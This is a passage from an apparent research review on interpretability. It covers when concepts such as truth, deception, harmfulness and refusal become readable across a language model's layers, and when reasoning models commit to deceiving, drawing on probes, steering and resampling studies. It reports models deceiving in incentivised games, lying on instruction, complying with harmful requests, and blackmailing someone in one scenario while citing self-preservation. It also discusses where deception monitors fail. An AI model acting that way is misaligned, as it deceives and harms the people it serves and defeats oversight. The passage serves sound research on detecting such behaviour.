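To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for a move into the long one. When they did this at the most responsive layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

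On harder, standard puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single steps. They got a box to move in a chosen new direction 49% of the time. They could get it to move in at least one of the alternative directions 82.5% of the time, which suggests that many failures came from the network avoiding pushes that would ruin the puzzle. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A probe predicted the player's own movements fairly well, but editing along its direction changed the chosen move only 7% of the time.

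The two Taufeeque papers give different impressions of how the network chooses between routes. The first found, with low confidence, no sign that the network holds several plans at once and compares their value. The second found that it does hold competing routes at the same time, and identified the weights through which they suppress each other, but the comparison does not depend on length. When Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one.

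The puzzle-playing network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner. The channels that hold the plan do not encode a route's length, so this preference is tacit, like the chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks.

### A goal held in eleven channels

A network can also contain many copies of a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

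About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. That layer has 32,768 numbers, and setting just one of them, in one of the 11 channels, to a high value often drew the network to the corresponding place. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so Mini and colleagues concluded that other parts of the network also track its position. This redundancy makes the position easy to read, since any of several channels will do, but makes it hard to confirm that an edit has removed every copy.

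Even a perfect reading of the cheese's position would not show where the network was heading, because that depended partly on the maze's layout. Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, using three distances measured in each maze. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

### What carries over to language models

These networks show that training a system to choose good next moves can produce plans that reach far beyond the next move. Small networks trained on a single game cannot show whether language models form plans of that length.

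The reading methods are harder to transfer. Jenner and colleagues took the best line from a puzzle database, and the Sokoban researchers labelled each square by letting the network finish and noting what it did. Both groups knew what form a plan would take before they looked for one. Researchers looking for a deception that nobody has anticipated would have no set of possible answers like the five per square in Sokoban.

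Jenner and colleagues could also use the board to guess where Leela represents future moves. Leela computes a move's score from the two squares that the move connects, so it might represent future moves on their squares too. In a language model, a claim that the trading agent will make three sentences later has no token of its own yet, so researchers have no such starting point.

When the Sokoban network changes its plan, it overwrites its memory, so the abandoned route disappears. A language model leaves the activations at earlier tokens unchanged as it writes, so a plan it has given up could remain readable there. A probe that read the whole grid of activations might then find both the old plan and the new one, and researchers would need a way to tell which one still affects the output.

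## At what depth do safety-relevant concepts first appear?

Researchers who study language models usually don't know in advance which layer to examine, so they search layer by layer. They choose a token position, train a separate probe at every layer and plot how well each probe performs. They have done this for truth, lying, harmfulness and refusal, and often name the layer at which a concept "appears", but that word can refer to four different depths.

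### Four meanings of depth

A concept is *first decodable* at the lowest layer where a probe beats chance on new examples. Decoding *peaks* at the layer where the probe is most accurate. The concept *first affects the output* at the lowest layer where changing its representation changes what the model writes. The decision *becomes final* at the layer after which the top-ranked answer no longer changes.

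The activations across all token positions at any one layer already determine the probabilities for the next token, but the answer that ranks first at a middle layer may not be the final one. In some chess puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer of the chess network Leela but not in its final output. Researchers can check which answer ranks first at each layer, or disable a later layer and see whether the output changes.

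The four depths need not come in the order listed. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B, then added the probes' directions to the activations to steer the model. The best layer for steering was sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection. One likely reason is that more layers can act on an early change, while a probe at a later layer can use the results of more of the model's computation.

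Layer 14 is near the middle of a 32-layer model but near the bottom of an 80-layer one, so it is fairer to compare depth as a fraction of total layers than to compare layer numbers.

### Truth and instructed lying

Of the safety-relevant concepts, truth has the clearest curves of probe performance by depth. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". They probed the last token of the prompt in seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At the first layer, the probes did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. They did best between 64% and 80% of the way through each model, at layer 16 of 24 in the smallest and layer 64 of 80 in the largest.

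The probes got worse past that point in every model. Probing the last layer instead of the best one lowered the AUROC by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest. The top layers prepare the next-token prediction, which may depend little on whether a statement is true.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that lie because the prompt tells them to. The models answered "True" or "False" to statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." One prompt called the model honest, another called it dishonest and told it to assess the statement incorrectly, and a third did neither. Llama-3.1-8B mostly complied. Its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the dishonest one.

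Long and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's answer from the token just before it. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, whichever prompt they used. They think this indicates that the model encodes its final decision fairly early. Yet they also suggest that the middle layers keep the true answer and later layers replace it with the false one.

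The probe results don't distinguish between these accounts. A model that lies on instruction says "True" to false statements and "False" to true ones, so a probe trained on its lies can predict the answer by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing the result. The peak at layer 14 could therefore mark where the model represents the statement's truth, and the choice to lie could come in a later layer.

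A second measurement gives better evidence about the lie itself. Long and colleagues split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders and compared the average features under different prompts. For statements about cities, Llama's activations diverged sharply between the honest and dishonest prompts around layers 10 to 15, but stayed close between the honest and neutral prompts. The instruction evidently changes the processing at that depth, although part of the difference may only reflect the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

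### Deceptive arguments and many directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models write persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, which gives a model more room to deceive than a one-word lie does. They then used probes to read the activation at the final token. They tested four Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek reasoning models, which were trained to work through problems before answering. The probes performed near chance in the early layers, did best at about two-thirds of depth and then declined slightly.

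Peak probe accuracy depended on the model. It was close to chance on the models with 1.5 billion parameters, about 80% on the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion, and about 90% on the 7-billion reasoning model. Some of the gain with size may come from cleaner examples. When asked to deceive, the smallest Qwen model produced an argument that counted as deceptive 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the largest.

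Boxo and colleagues also tested whether deception lies along one direction in activation space. They trained a probe, deleted the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. That took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for two of the larger models. These counts probably overstate the number of separate concepts, because a probe trained on limited data finds its direction only roughly and leaves some of the same signal behind. Still, we shouldn't expect deleting a single "deception direction" to remove the information. All of these directions were present in one activation, so their number alone doesn't show that a snapshot is insufficient.

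Boxo and colleagues doubt that their setup captures true deception, because the models argued for wrong answers on request. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this work as one reason to think a general deception detector would need richer training data and more flexible probes.

### Dishonesty instilled by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) gives a very different curve. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, made two versions of each of five models, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes on activations averaged over all tokens distinguished the two versions perfectly at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and layer 3 in Gemma-2-9B. The score rose slowly only in Pythia-1.4B, where it peaked at layer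 23 of 24.

A probe can separate the two sets of activations by detecting which network produced them, since the networks have different weights, so its success at layer 1 does not show that dishonesty appears there. Zolfaghari tested this by fine-tuning two more versions on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes separated those almost perfectly too, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 from the first layer.

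The honesty direction was largely distinct from the one that separated these control versions, so the probes may have picked up something about the answers as well. But when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Steering along the honesty direction gave no reliable evidence that the models use it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

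A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the next token, a chat-format token that marks the end of the instruction. A probe placed one token off could therefore pick up the wrong concept.

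The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B they were most alike around layer 12, where a probe for one would be hard to distinguish from a probe for the other. They diverged between layers 20 and 28, and by layer 27 they were nearly at right angles, so a prompt could strongly activate one and hardly affect the other.

Naming the two directions "harmfulness" and "refusal" is partly an interpretation. Chua and colleagues computed both by comparing the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at different tokens. If a model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, the two concepts sort the prompts identically, so the labels alone can't distinguish them. Better evidence comes from cases where a model accepts a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one, and from earlier experiments in which removing the refusal direction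 stopped models from refusing.

Harmfulness can also become detectable later in the text. With some disguised requests, Llama's activations showed no sign of harm at the end of the prompt but did while it was writing the answer. Checking other layers at the prompt would not have been enough to detect harm in these requests.

"Harmfulness" covers several concepts, which can appear at different depths. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, used sparse autoencoders to examine four layers of Llama-3.1-8B as it read harmful requests. At layer 3, the active features mostly concerned single words and phrases, such as "lying" and "spying". At layer 7 they concerned concrete dangers such as bomb-making, at layer 11 fraud and hiding evidence, and at layer 15 broad categories such as illegal activity and abuse. The boundaries are rough because these are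 representative features from selected layers. Still, probes at layers 3 and 15 could both detect "harm" while responding to different things.

Li and colleagues then measured which layers affect refusal. They scaled a layer's attention and MLP down by 20%, then up by 20%, and compared how many harmful requests the model refused. Across 18 languages, the layer with the largest overall effect in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 8, about a quarter of the way up the model. The effect also peaked around layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean, and at layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. In Qwen3-32B, the most influential layer overall was layer 42 of 64, about two-thirds of the way up. These results do not show that the layers deal with safety in particular, since scaling a layer could also affect how well the model understands the request.

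### Recognising harm and answering anyway

An experiment in *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, October 2026) distinguishes between being able to read a concept in a model's internal state and the model making the decision that concept should lead to. Li and Harris studied models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. Skipping layers had made these models less safe. On one set of harmful requests, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time, while FlexiDepth, a version that can skip layers in its upper half, did so 41.67% of the time.

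Li and Harris first tested when the missing layers mattered. Restoring all of them while FlexiDepth processed the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%, but restoring them only while the model generated its answer left it at 36.4%. The additional harm therefore came mostly from how the model processed the prompt.

They then restored one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt, on requests where the rate started at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 lowered it to 21.9%, layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and layer 32 made no difference. Each test added the same amount of computation, so the number of layers that ran cannot explain the result.

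Li and Harris tested whether the model needed these layers to detect harmful requests by training a probe at every layer on the final token of the prompt. At layer 16, halfway through the model, the probe already separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. However, 62 of 200 harmful prompts still registered as harmful at layer 20 and received a harmful answer anyway.

Finally, Li and Harris switched single layers on or off for the same prompt. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, and the layer-16 probe marked it clearly as harmful. The model refused when layer 21 was running but wrote the report when that layer was skipped. Another prompt, which the probe also marked as harmful, asked for an exposé based on unverified online claims. The model refused it when layer 20 was running but complied when that layer was skipped.

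Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals did not change. Running a missing layer produced a refusal in one case. Most refusals therefore did not depend on any single layer tested, which would fit a network with several routes to the same result.

In another test, Li and Harris copied the layer-16 activation at the last token of a harmful prompt into the model's run on a harmless prompt, which asked for a tutorial on repairing security flaws. The model began by saying that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then explained how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size did not produce this opening. The layer-16 activation can therefore affect how the model responds, but here it was not enough to cause a full refusal.

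These experiments show that the outcome can still depend on later layers even after a correct reading at layer 16. They do not show that an unmodified Llama's judgment changes at layer 21, because they disturb the network in a way that ordinary use does not, and FlexiDepth was already unusually easy to tip into harmful answers. Li and Harris used this finding to train SafeDepth, a system that chooses which layers to run with safety in mind. On a set of disguised requests, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from FlexiDepth's 55.44% to 25.25%, still well above the full model's 9.00%.

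### The depths compared

The table shows the main results on a common scale. Most concern decoding, and only the last two rows come from changing the network.

| Concept | Model | Token position | Which depth | Layer and share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Last token of the prompt | Peak decoding | 64–80% |
| Answer when told to lie | Llama-3.1-8B | Just before the answer | Peak decoding | 14 of 32 (44%) |
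| Answer when told to lie | Gemma-2-9B | Just before the answer | Peak decoding | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Deceptive argument | Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, 1.5B to 14B | Last token of the argument | Peak decoding | About 67% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | Four models, 2B to 9B | Average of all tokens | First perfect decoding | Layers 1–3 (3–8%) |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | Pythia-1.4B | Average of all tokens | Peak decoding | 23 of 24 (96%) |
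| Harmful request | Llama-3-8B | Last token of the prompt | Already decodable | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | All tokens | Strongest effect on output | Layer 8 (about 25%) |
| Refusal | Llama-3-8B with skipped layers | Tokens of the prompt | Outcome still reversible | 21 of 32 (66%) |

### Why the numbers disagree

Some of the spread comes from comparing different kinds of depth, but even the decoding results range from layer 1 to the top of the network. The wording of the examples is probably the largest cause. Wu and Wei tested 14 publicly available safety datasets with a classifier that used only which words and short phrases each text contained, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all of them. If words such as "bomb" predict the label, a probe can succeed in the lowest layers, before the network represents what the request means. On Wu and Wei's matched pairs, where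 the words barely predict the label, a probe on the first layer performed near chance.

The same problem affects tests of deception in which a prompt calls the model honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio avoid the most obvious leak by reading only the tokens of the reply, which are identical in both cases. But attention can still carry the word "deceptive" from the prompt into those tokens, so a curve that rises at some layer may show where attention copied the instruction.

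The type of probe matters as well. Averaging over all tokens picks up faint differences that a single token might not reveal, which may have helped Zolfaghari's probes to succeed so early. The method of finding a direction also affects the result. Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression, which fits a boundary between two groups, with simply subtracting one group's average from the other's. The first detected deception better, while the second steered it better, and for sycophancy the pattern reversed. Making the probe more complicated seems to matter less. For truth, Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on the same layer and found almost no change on average. (They also studied how accuracy scales with model size and what probes gain from reading every layer.)

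Training changes what a probe can read from a model's internal state. Zolfaghari's fine-tuned pairs are the extreme case, but ordinary training also has an effect. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate stages, the probe's AUROC for truth rose from 0.71 early in training to 0.89 in the released base model. Wu and Wei also found truth easier to read in the chat versions of Qwen2.5 than in the base versions. Their best-layer figures come from base models, whereas Long and colleagues used chat models, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

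Concepts are easier to read in larger models, but model size has no clear effect on how deep they are. Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, in order of size, the best layer for truth was at 67%, 64%, 75%, 68%, 65%, 70% and 80% of depth. Apart from the last, these figures show little sign of a trend. The difficulty of the material may matter more. When Long and colleagues moved from simple statements to ones joined by "and" or "or", the peak in Llama moved from layer 14 to layer 16. Recalling where an obscure person served may likewise take more layers than recalling which country Tokyo is in, which could help explain why Wu and Wei's peaks are so much deeper.

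### The model's own intent

These probes measure the harmfulness of the user's request. A model that represents a request as harmful and refuses it may have no intention of harming or deceiving anyone. If the trading agent's manager asked for help with fraud, a harmfulness probe might give a high score even if the agent then reported the manager. The probe might also give a low score when the agent lied in answer to an innocent question.

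A probe trained to detect deception in one model may also respond to deception by another. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents under pressure, describes a probe at layer 27 of the model GLM-4.7-Flash. When researchers gave GLM records of tasks that Google's Gemini had carried out, the probe detected where Gemini had falsified something, with an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had not chosen any of those actions, so the probe can't have been detecting the intention behind them. It presumably responded to signs of falsification in the text.

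*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) studies something closer to the model's own aims. The researchers trained two versions of Mistral 7B to be equally hostile, one that lied about its hostility and one that rationalised it. A probe meant to detect intent identified the lying version 96% of the time but missed the other. The paper attributes this to a lack of internal conflict in the second version. If so, the probe detected a conflict between what the model said and what it represented internally, and the layer where it worked best does not show the depth at which hostile intent appears.

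Very little is known about the depth at which an intention to deceive first appears, and the usual method is poorly suited to finding out. Researchers draw a curve by comparing deceptive cases with honest ones. If both start from the same prompt, their grids are identical until the replies differ. If the prompts differ, a probe may detect that difference instead of the intention. Closely matched prompts would reduce this problem, but researchers would also need a model that deceives for a goal of its own, and would have to run the causal test for a plan at each layer.

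## When in its reasoning does a model commit to deceiving?

If two runs of a model start from the same prompt and only one ends in a lie, the difference must have arisen while the model was writing. Before they answer, reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning in ordinary language, often dozens of sentences long. It becomes part of the token sequence that determines the reply, so a snapshot taken at the end of the prompt could come too early to show what the model will do.

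Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, tried to find the sentence at which a model becomes likely to deceive.

### Five settings in which deception pays

Five experimental settings give a model private information and a reason to misuse it. No prompt contains an instruction to deceive. A program labels each outcome by comparing the model's action with the true state of the game, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was misleading.

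| Setting | The model's position | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | A card player who wants to empty its hand | Playing face-down cards that do not match the rank it has to claim |
| Maze Guide | A guide who knows the shortest route and earns more if the explorer takes longer | Recommending a direction that is not on a shortest route |
| Investment Advisor | An adviser who earns commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest volatility |
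| Car Sales | A seller who knows the car's defects | Concealing or playing down a known defect |
| Offer Negotiation | A job candidate who wants more pay | Claiming a better offer from another employer that it does not have |

These labels cover more than strategic deception. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that Maze Guide counts any poor direction as deceptive, including one the model gives by mistake. Some prompts also come close to suggesting deception. The adviser's prompt describes it as self-interested, and the car seller has to choose between two actions named "disclose issue" and "conceal issue". Because the goal comes from the prompt and the deceptive act is often one of the options the model is given, the study shows when a model settles on a deceptive action. That may not be when it forms an intention to deceive, if it forms one at all.

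### Fixing the beginning and sampling the rest

The study used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Merrill and Srivastava sampled several runs from each starting state and discarded the state unless it had produced both an honest run and a deceptive one. They then kept one run of each kind per remaining state, which gave them 100,000 reasoning traces.

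Their method, *counterfactual localization*, cuts a trace after sentence $k$, keeps everything up to that point and has the model finish the trace 50 times. The deception rate at that sentence is the share of continuations that end deceptively:

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. The effect of a sentence is the change in this rate:

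$$\Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1)$$

A sentence with $\Delta_k > 0.3$ is a deceptive *commitment juncture*, and one with $\Delta_k < -0.3$ is an honest one.

The threshold of 0.3 is meant to exclude sampling noise. A rate estimated from 50 samples has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50} \approx 0.071$. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.071^2 + 0.071^2} \approx 0.10$, so a change of 0.3 is about three standard errors. Noise will still produce some false junctures, in at most roughly 2% of traces with about 14 readings each.

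Suppose the trading agent reasons in five sentences before it answers its manager, with these invented deception rates:

| Sentence | Deception rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager wants to know why I bought the shares. | 0.10 | |
| 2. The trade made a good profit. | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 3. Company policy forbids trading on tips. | 0.15 | +0.03 |
| 4. It would be better to point to market data. | 0.62 | +0.47 |
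| 5. I can mention that trading volume was rising. | 0.90 | +0.28 |

Only the fourth sentence is a juncture. The fifth also matters a great deal but falls just short of the threshold, and with 50 samples it could easily have crossed it.

After the third sentence, even a perfect reading of the model's full state would reveal only a 15% chance of deception. The fourth sentence raises that chance to 62%, but the average over all the sentences the model might have written next is still 15%, so other possible sentences must lower it. If they lowered it to 3%, the model would write a sentence like the fourth about one time in five.

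The activations therefore can't already have held the decision to deceive before the fourth sentence. If they had, most continuations from the third sentence would also have ended in deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a similar argument using a guessing game. A model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". If the software adds no randomness up to that point, every run is in the same state. If randomness is then switched on for the answer and the model gives different numbers in different runs, it can't have chosen each run's number beforehand.

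To save computation, Merrill and Srivastava searched each trace for the point where the rate first exceeded 50%, then tested more sentences around the steepest rise. They tested 14 or 15 sentences per trace, out of an average of 43 to 70. In a check on 100 short traces, they tested every sentence with 100 continuations. Samples of 50 continuations located the large jumps to within one sentence 94.4% of the time. The work still used about 24 graphics processors for six weeks, so the method suits research but not monitoring a model in use.

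### Where the junctures fall

The positions in the table are averages for the first juncture in each trace that has one, where 50% means halfway through the reasoning.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Position | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
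| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

When a deceptive trace has a juncture, it tends to come between 57% and 67% of the way through. But in three of the four models, most deceptive traces have none. How often junctures occur depends as much on the setting as on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Maze Guide, 81.8% of deceptive traces contain a juncture. For GPT-OSS-20B in Investment Advisor, only 2.2% do, which is about as many as noise could produce.

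Merrill and Srivastava paid online workers to check the junctures in two tests, each with 100 examples and five workers per example. In the first, workers read part of a trace that would end deceptively and predicted the model's action. The majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the text stopped just before the juncture and in 78.7% when it included the juncture. In the second test, workers read the whole trace and marked the earliest sentence at which the decision was clear. In 34.2% of responses, workers said that no sentence made it clear. When workers picked a sentence, the majority choice matched the computed juncture 96.8% of the time.

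A juncture is usually a sentence that states the decision, such as "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable" in a maze where turning right is the wrong move. Someone reading the reasoning could catch many of these sentences without looking at activations. Reading might not work for a model that had learned to keep such sentences out of its reasoning, and nothing in these tests encouraged the models to do that.

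### Detecting junctures in an unfamiliar setting

To find out whether deceptive junctures share an internal signature, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Each classifier used information about a trace up to and including a given sentence to classify that sentence as a deceptive juncture or not.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC, range over the four models |
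|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 0.47–0.54 |
| Final-layer activation at the sentence's last token | 0.65–0.71 |
| Attention patterns | 0.64–0.73 |
| Attention patterns and a compressed version of the activation | 0.70–0.76 |

Word counts failed because the words that accompany a decision to deceive differ between settings, such as "commission" in one and "conceal" in another. These differences didn't trouble the human readers, so a second language model reading the text would have been a fairer comparison than word counts.

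The second row of the table is a snapshot in the strict sense, and it contains some information about the juncture. The row may understate how much a single activation can reveal, since probes for truth and deception usually work best well below the final layer. The attention features measure how much the last token of a sentence attends to that sentence compared with earlier text, and how this balance shifts from one sentence to the next. These shifts were among the most useful features, and a snapshot can't capture them.

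None of these classifiers is accurate enough to serve as an alarm. Their input also includes the juncture sentence, so they detect a commitment the model has just written. The results don't show that the commitment could be predicted a sentence earlier.

Merrill and Srivastava also looked for attention heads that help cause the deceptive sentence. They selected between 8 and 128 heads per model using the Bluff setting, then replaced the heads' outputs during the deceptive sentence with outputs from an honest continuation of the same trace. In the other settings, this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens by 31% to 77% on average. The largest drop was in GPT-OSS-20B, but replacing the same heads' outputs with ones from unrelated deceptive sentences lowered the probability by 69%, so most of the effect in that model may come from disrupting it. The difference was much larger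 in the two Qwen models, where the honest outputs lowered the probability by 53% and 48%, and the unrelated deceptive ones by 19% and 21%.

Changing the model's behaviour was harder. The researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after a cut just before the juncture, which lowered the average deception rate from 63.0% to 51.9%. The model could still return to the deceptive option later in its reasoning.

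### Traces without a juncture

If a deceptive trace has no juncture, the model could have drifted towards deception in small steps, or deception could have been likely from the start. The study can't show how often a prompt settles the outcome, because Merrill and Srivastava discarded every starting state that had produced only honest runs or only deceptive ones. An early reading would have been most likely to succeed in those states.

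The results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that some of the remaining states were also lopsided. If a state leads to deception 80% of the time, the deception rate can rise by only 0.2 in a deceptive trace, so it cannot jump by 0.3 unless it first falls. In an honest trace from the same state, the rate has to fall by 0.8. GPT-OSS-20B shows this pattern, with junctures in 16.0% of deceptive traces and 71.0% of honest ones, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model shows the reverse. The share of traces with a juncture may therefore partly reflect how likely deception was at the prompt. Comparing the rates before the first sentence would test this explanation.

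A model can also drift towards an answer gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the trace and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. One sign of the hint's influence was that the word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. If deception developed in this way, no single sentence would mark the decision to deceive, so a detector trained on junctures would miss it.

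In the same paper, Macar and colleagues also resampled traces from a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. A model can bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, which complicates any test of a single sentence. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, then measured how the outcome changed. Removing sentences that formed the plan, such as a proposal to email the victim, had the largest effect. Removing sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect, even though they read like the clearest statements of intent in the trace. A probe that detected the same motive in the activations might be equally misleading about what causes the blackmail.

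### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning ends

Other studies have predicted outcomes much earlier. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave reasoning models harmful requests and used a linear probe to predict whether the final response would be safe. The probe read the last layer at the end of a sentence. Its F1 score was about 50 out of 100 before the reasoning began and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. In a related test, guessing at random in proportion to the number of safe responses scored 27. The probe also did better than text-based monitors, including GPT-4.1. In one trace, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but then gave the harmful instructions.

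Chan and colleagues compared different requests, so their result may not show that the decision exists early. A probe could score 50 at the start by learning which kinds of request a model tends to refuse. Merrill and Srivastava compared runs from the same starting state, so any probe at the end of the prompt would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on their pairs. The two results are compatible, because a prompt can make one outcome more likely without determining what happens in an individual run. Chan and colleagues also studied compliance with harmful requests, which need not involve deception.

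A model's choice of action can also be readable early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models would call a software tool or reply without one. Just before the first token of reasoning, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Steering the models along the direction that separated the two options changed between 7% and 79% of their choices, depending on the model and benchmark. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

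A model's written reasoning can therefore justify a choice that something else caused. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the steering throughout the reasoning as well as at the prompt, so they did not show that the early activation alone determines the action. As in Chan and colleagues' work, much of the answer may also be predictable from the prompt, which shows whether a suitable tool is available.

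A probe can show which answer a model favours before it starts reasoning, but later text can still change that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small models at the last token before their reasoning began. On questions about anachronisms, the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.988. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with an incorrect argument, every model switched its answer more than half the time.

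Their probes did worse on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped the models most, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.88. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Probes could often read the final answer to a factual recall question near the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the model worked. These probes combined activations from many tokens. Linear probes that read a single token did little better than chance at any layer or position. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to the answer being represented only at certain tokens.

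### An answer the model is about to write

A probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next few words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates before choosing one. They read Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it named a candidate that it would later reject. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, while another identified its final answer 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Near the end of the reasoning, accuracy for the final answer rose from chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it to 85.7% one token before.

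Similarly, a deception probe could raise a false alarm when the trading agent writes a denial in its reasoning and then rejects it.

This doesn't explain every early reading. Han and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions. Their probe, which read all the reasoning so far, identified the final answer much better than the next candidate. Since the model, the task and the type of probe all changed, they can't tell which change reversed the result.

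### Settled before it is computed

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) also looks for a decisive sentence, but in reasoning about mathematics, logic and science. The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems, one sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as any other. The position of this sentence depended mostly on the model. It came 13–23% of the way through for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. After it, the models often kept checking their work and expressing doubt, with almost no effect on the answer. The researchers left out problems that a model could already solve without reasoning, so their averages, like the junctures, exclude many cases where the answer was available from the start.

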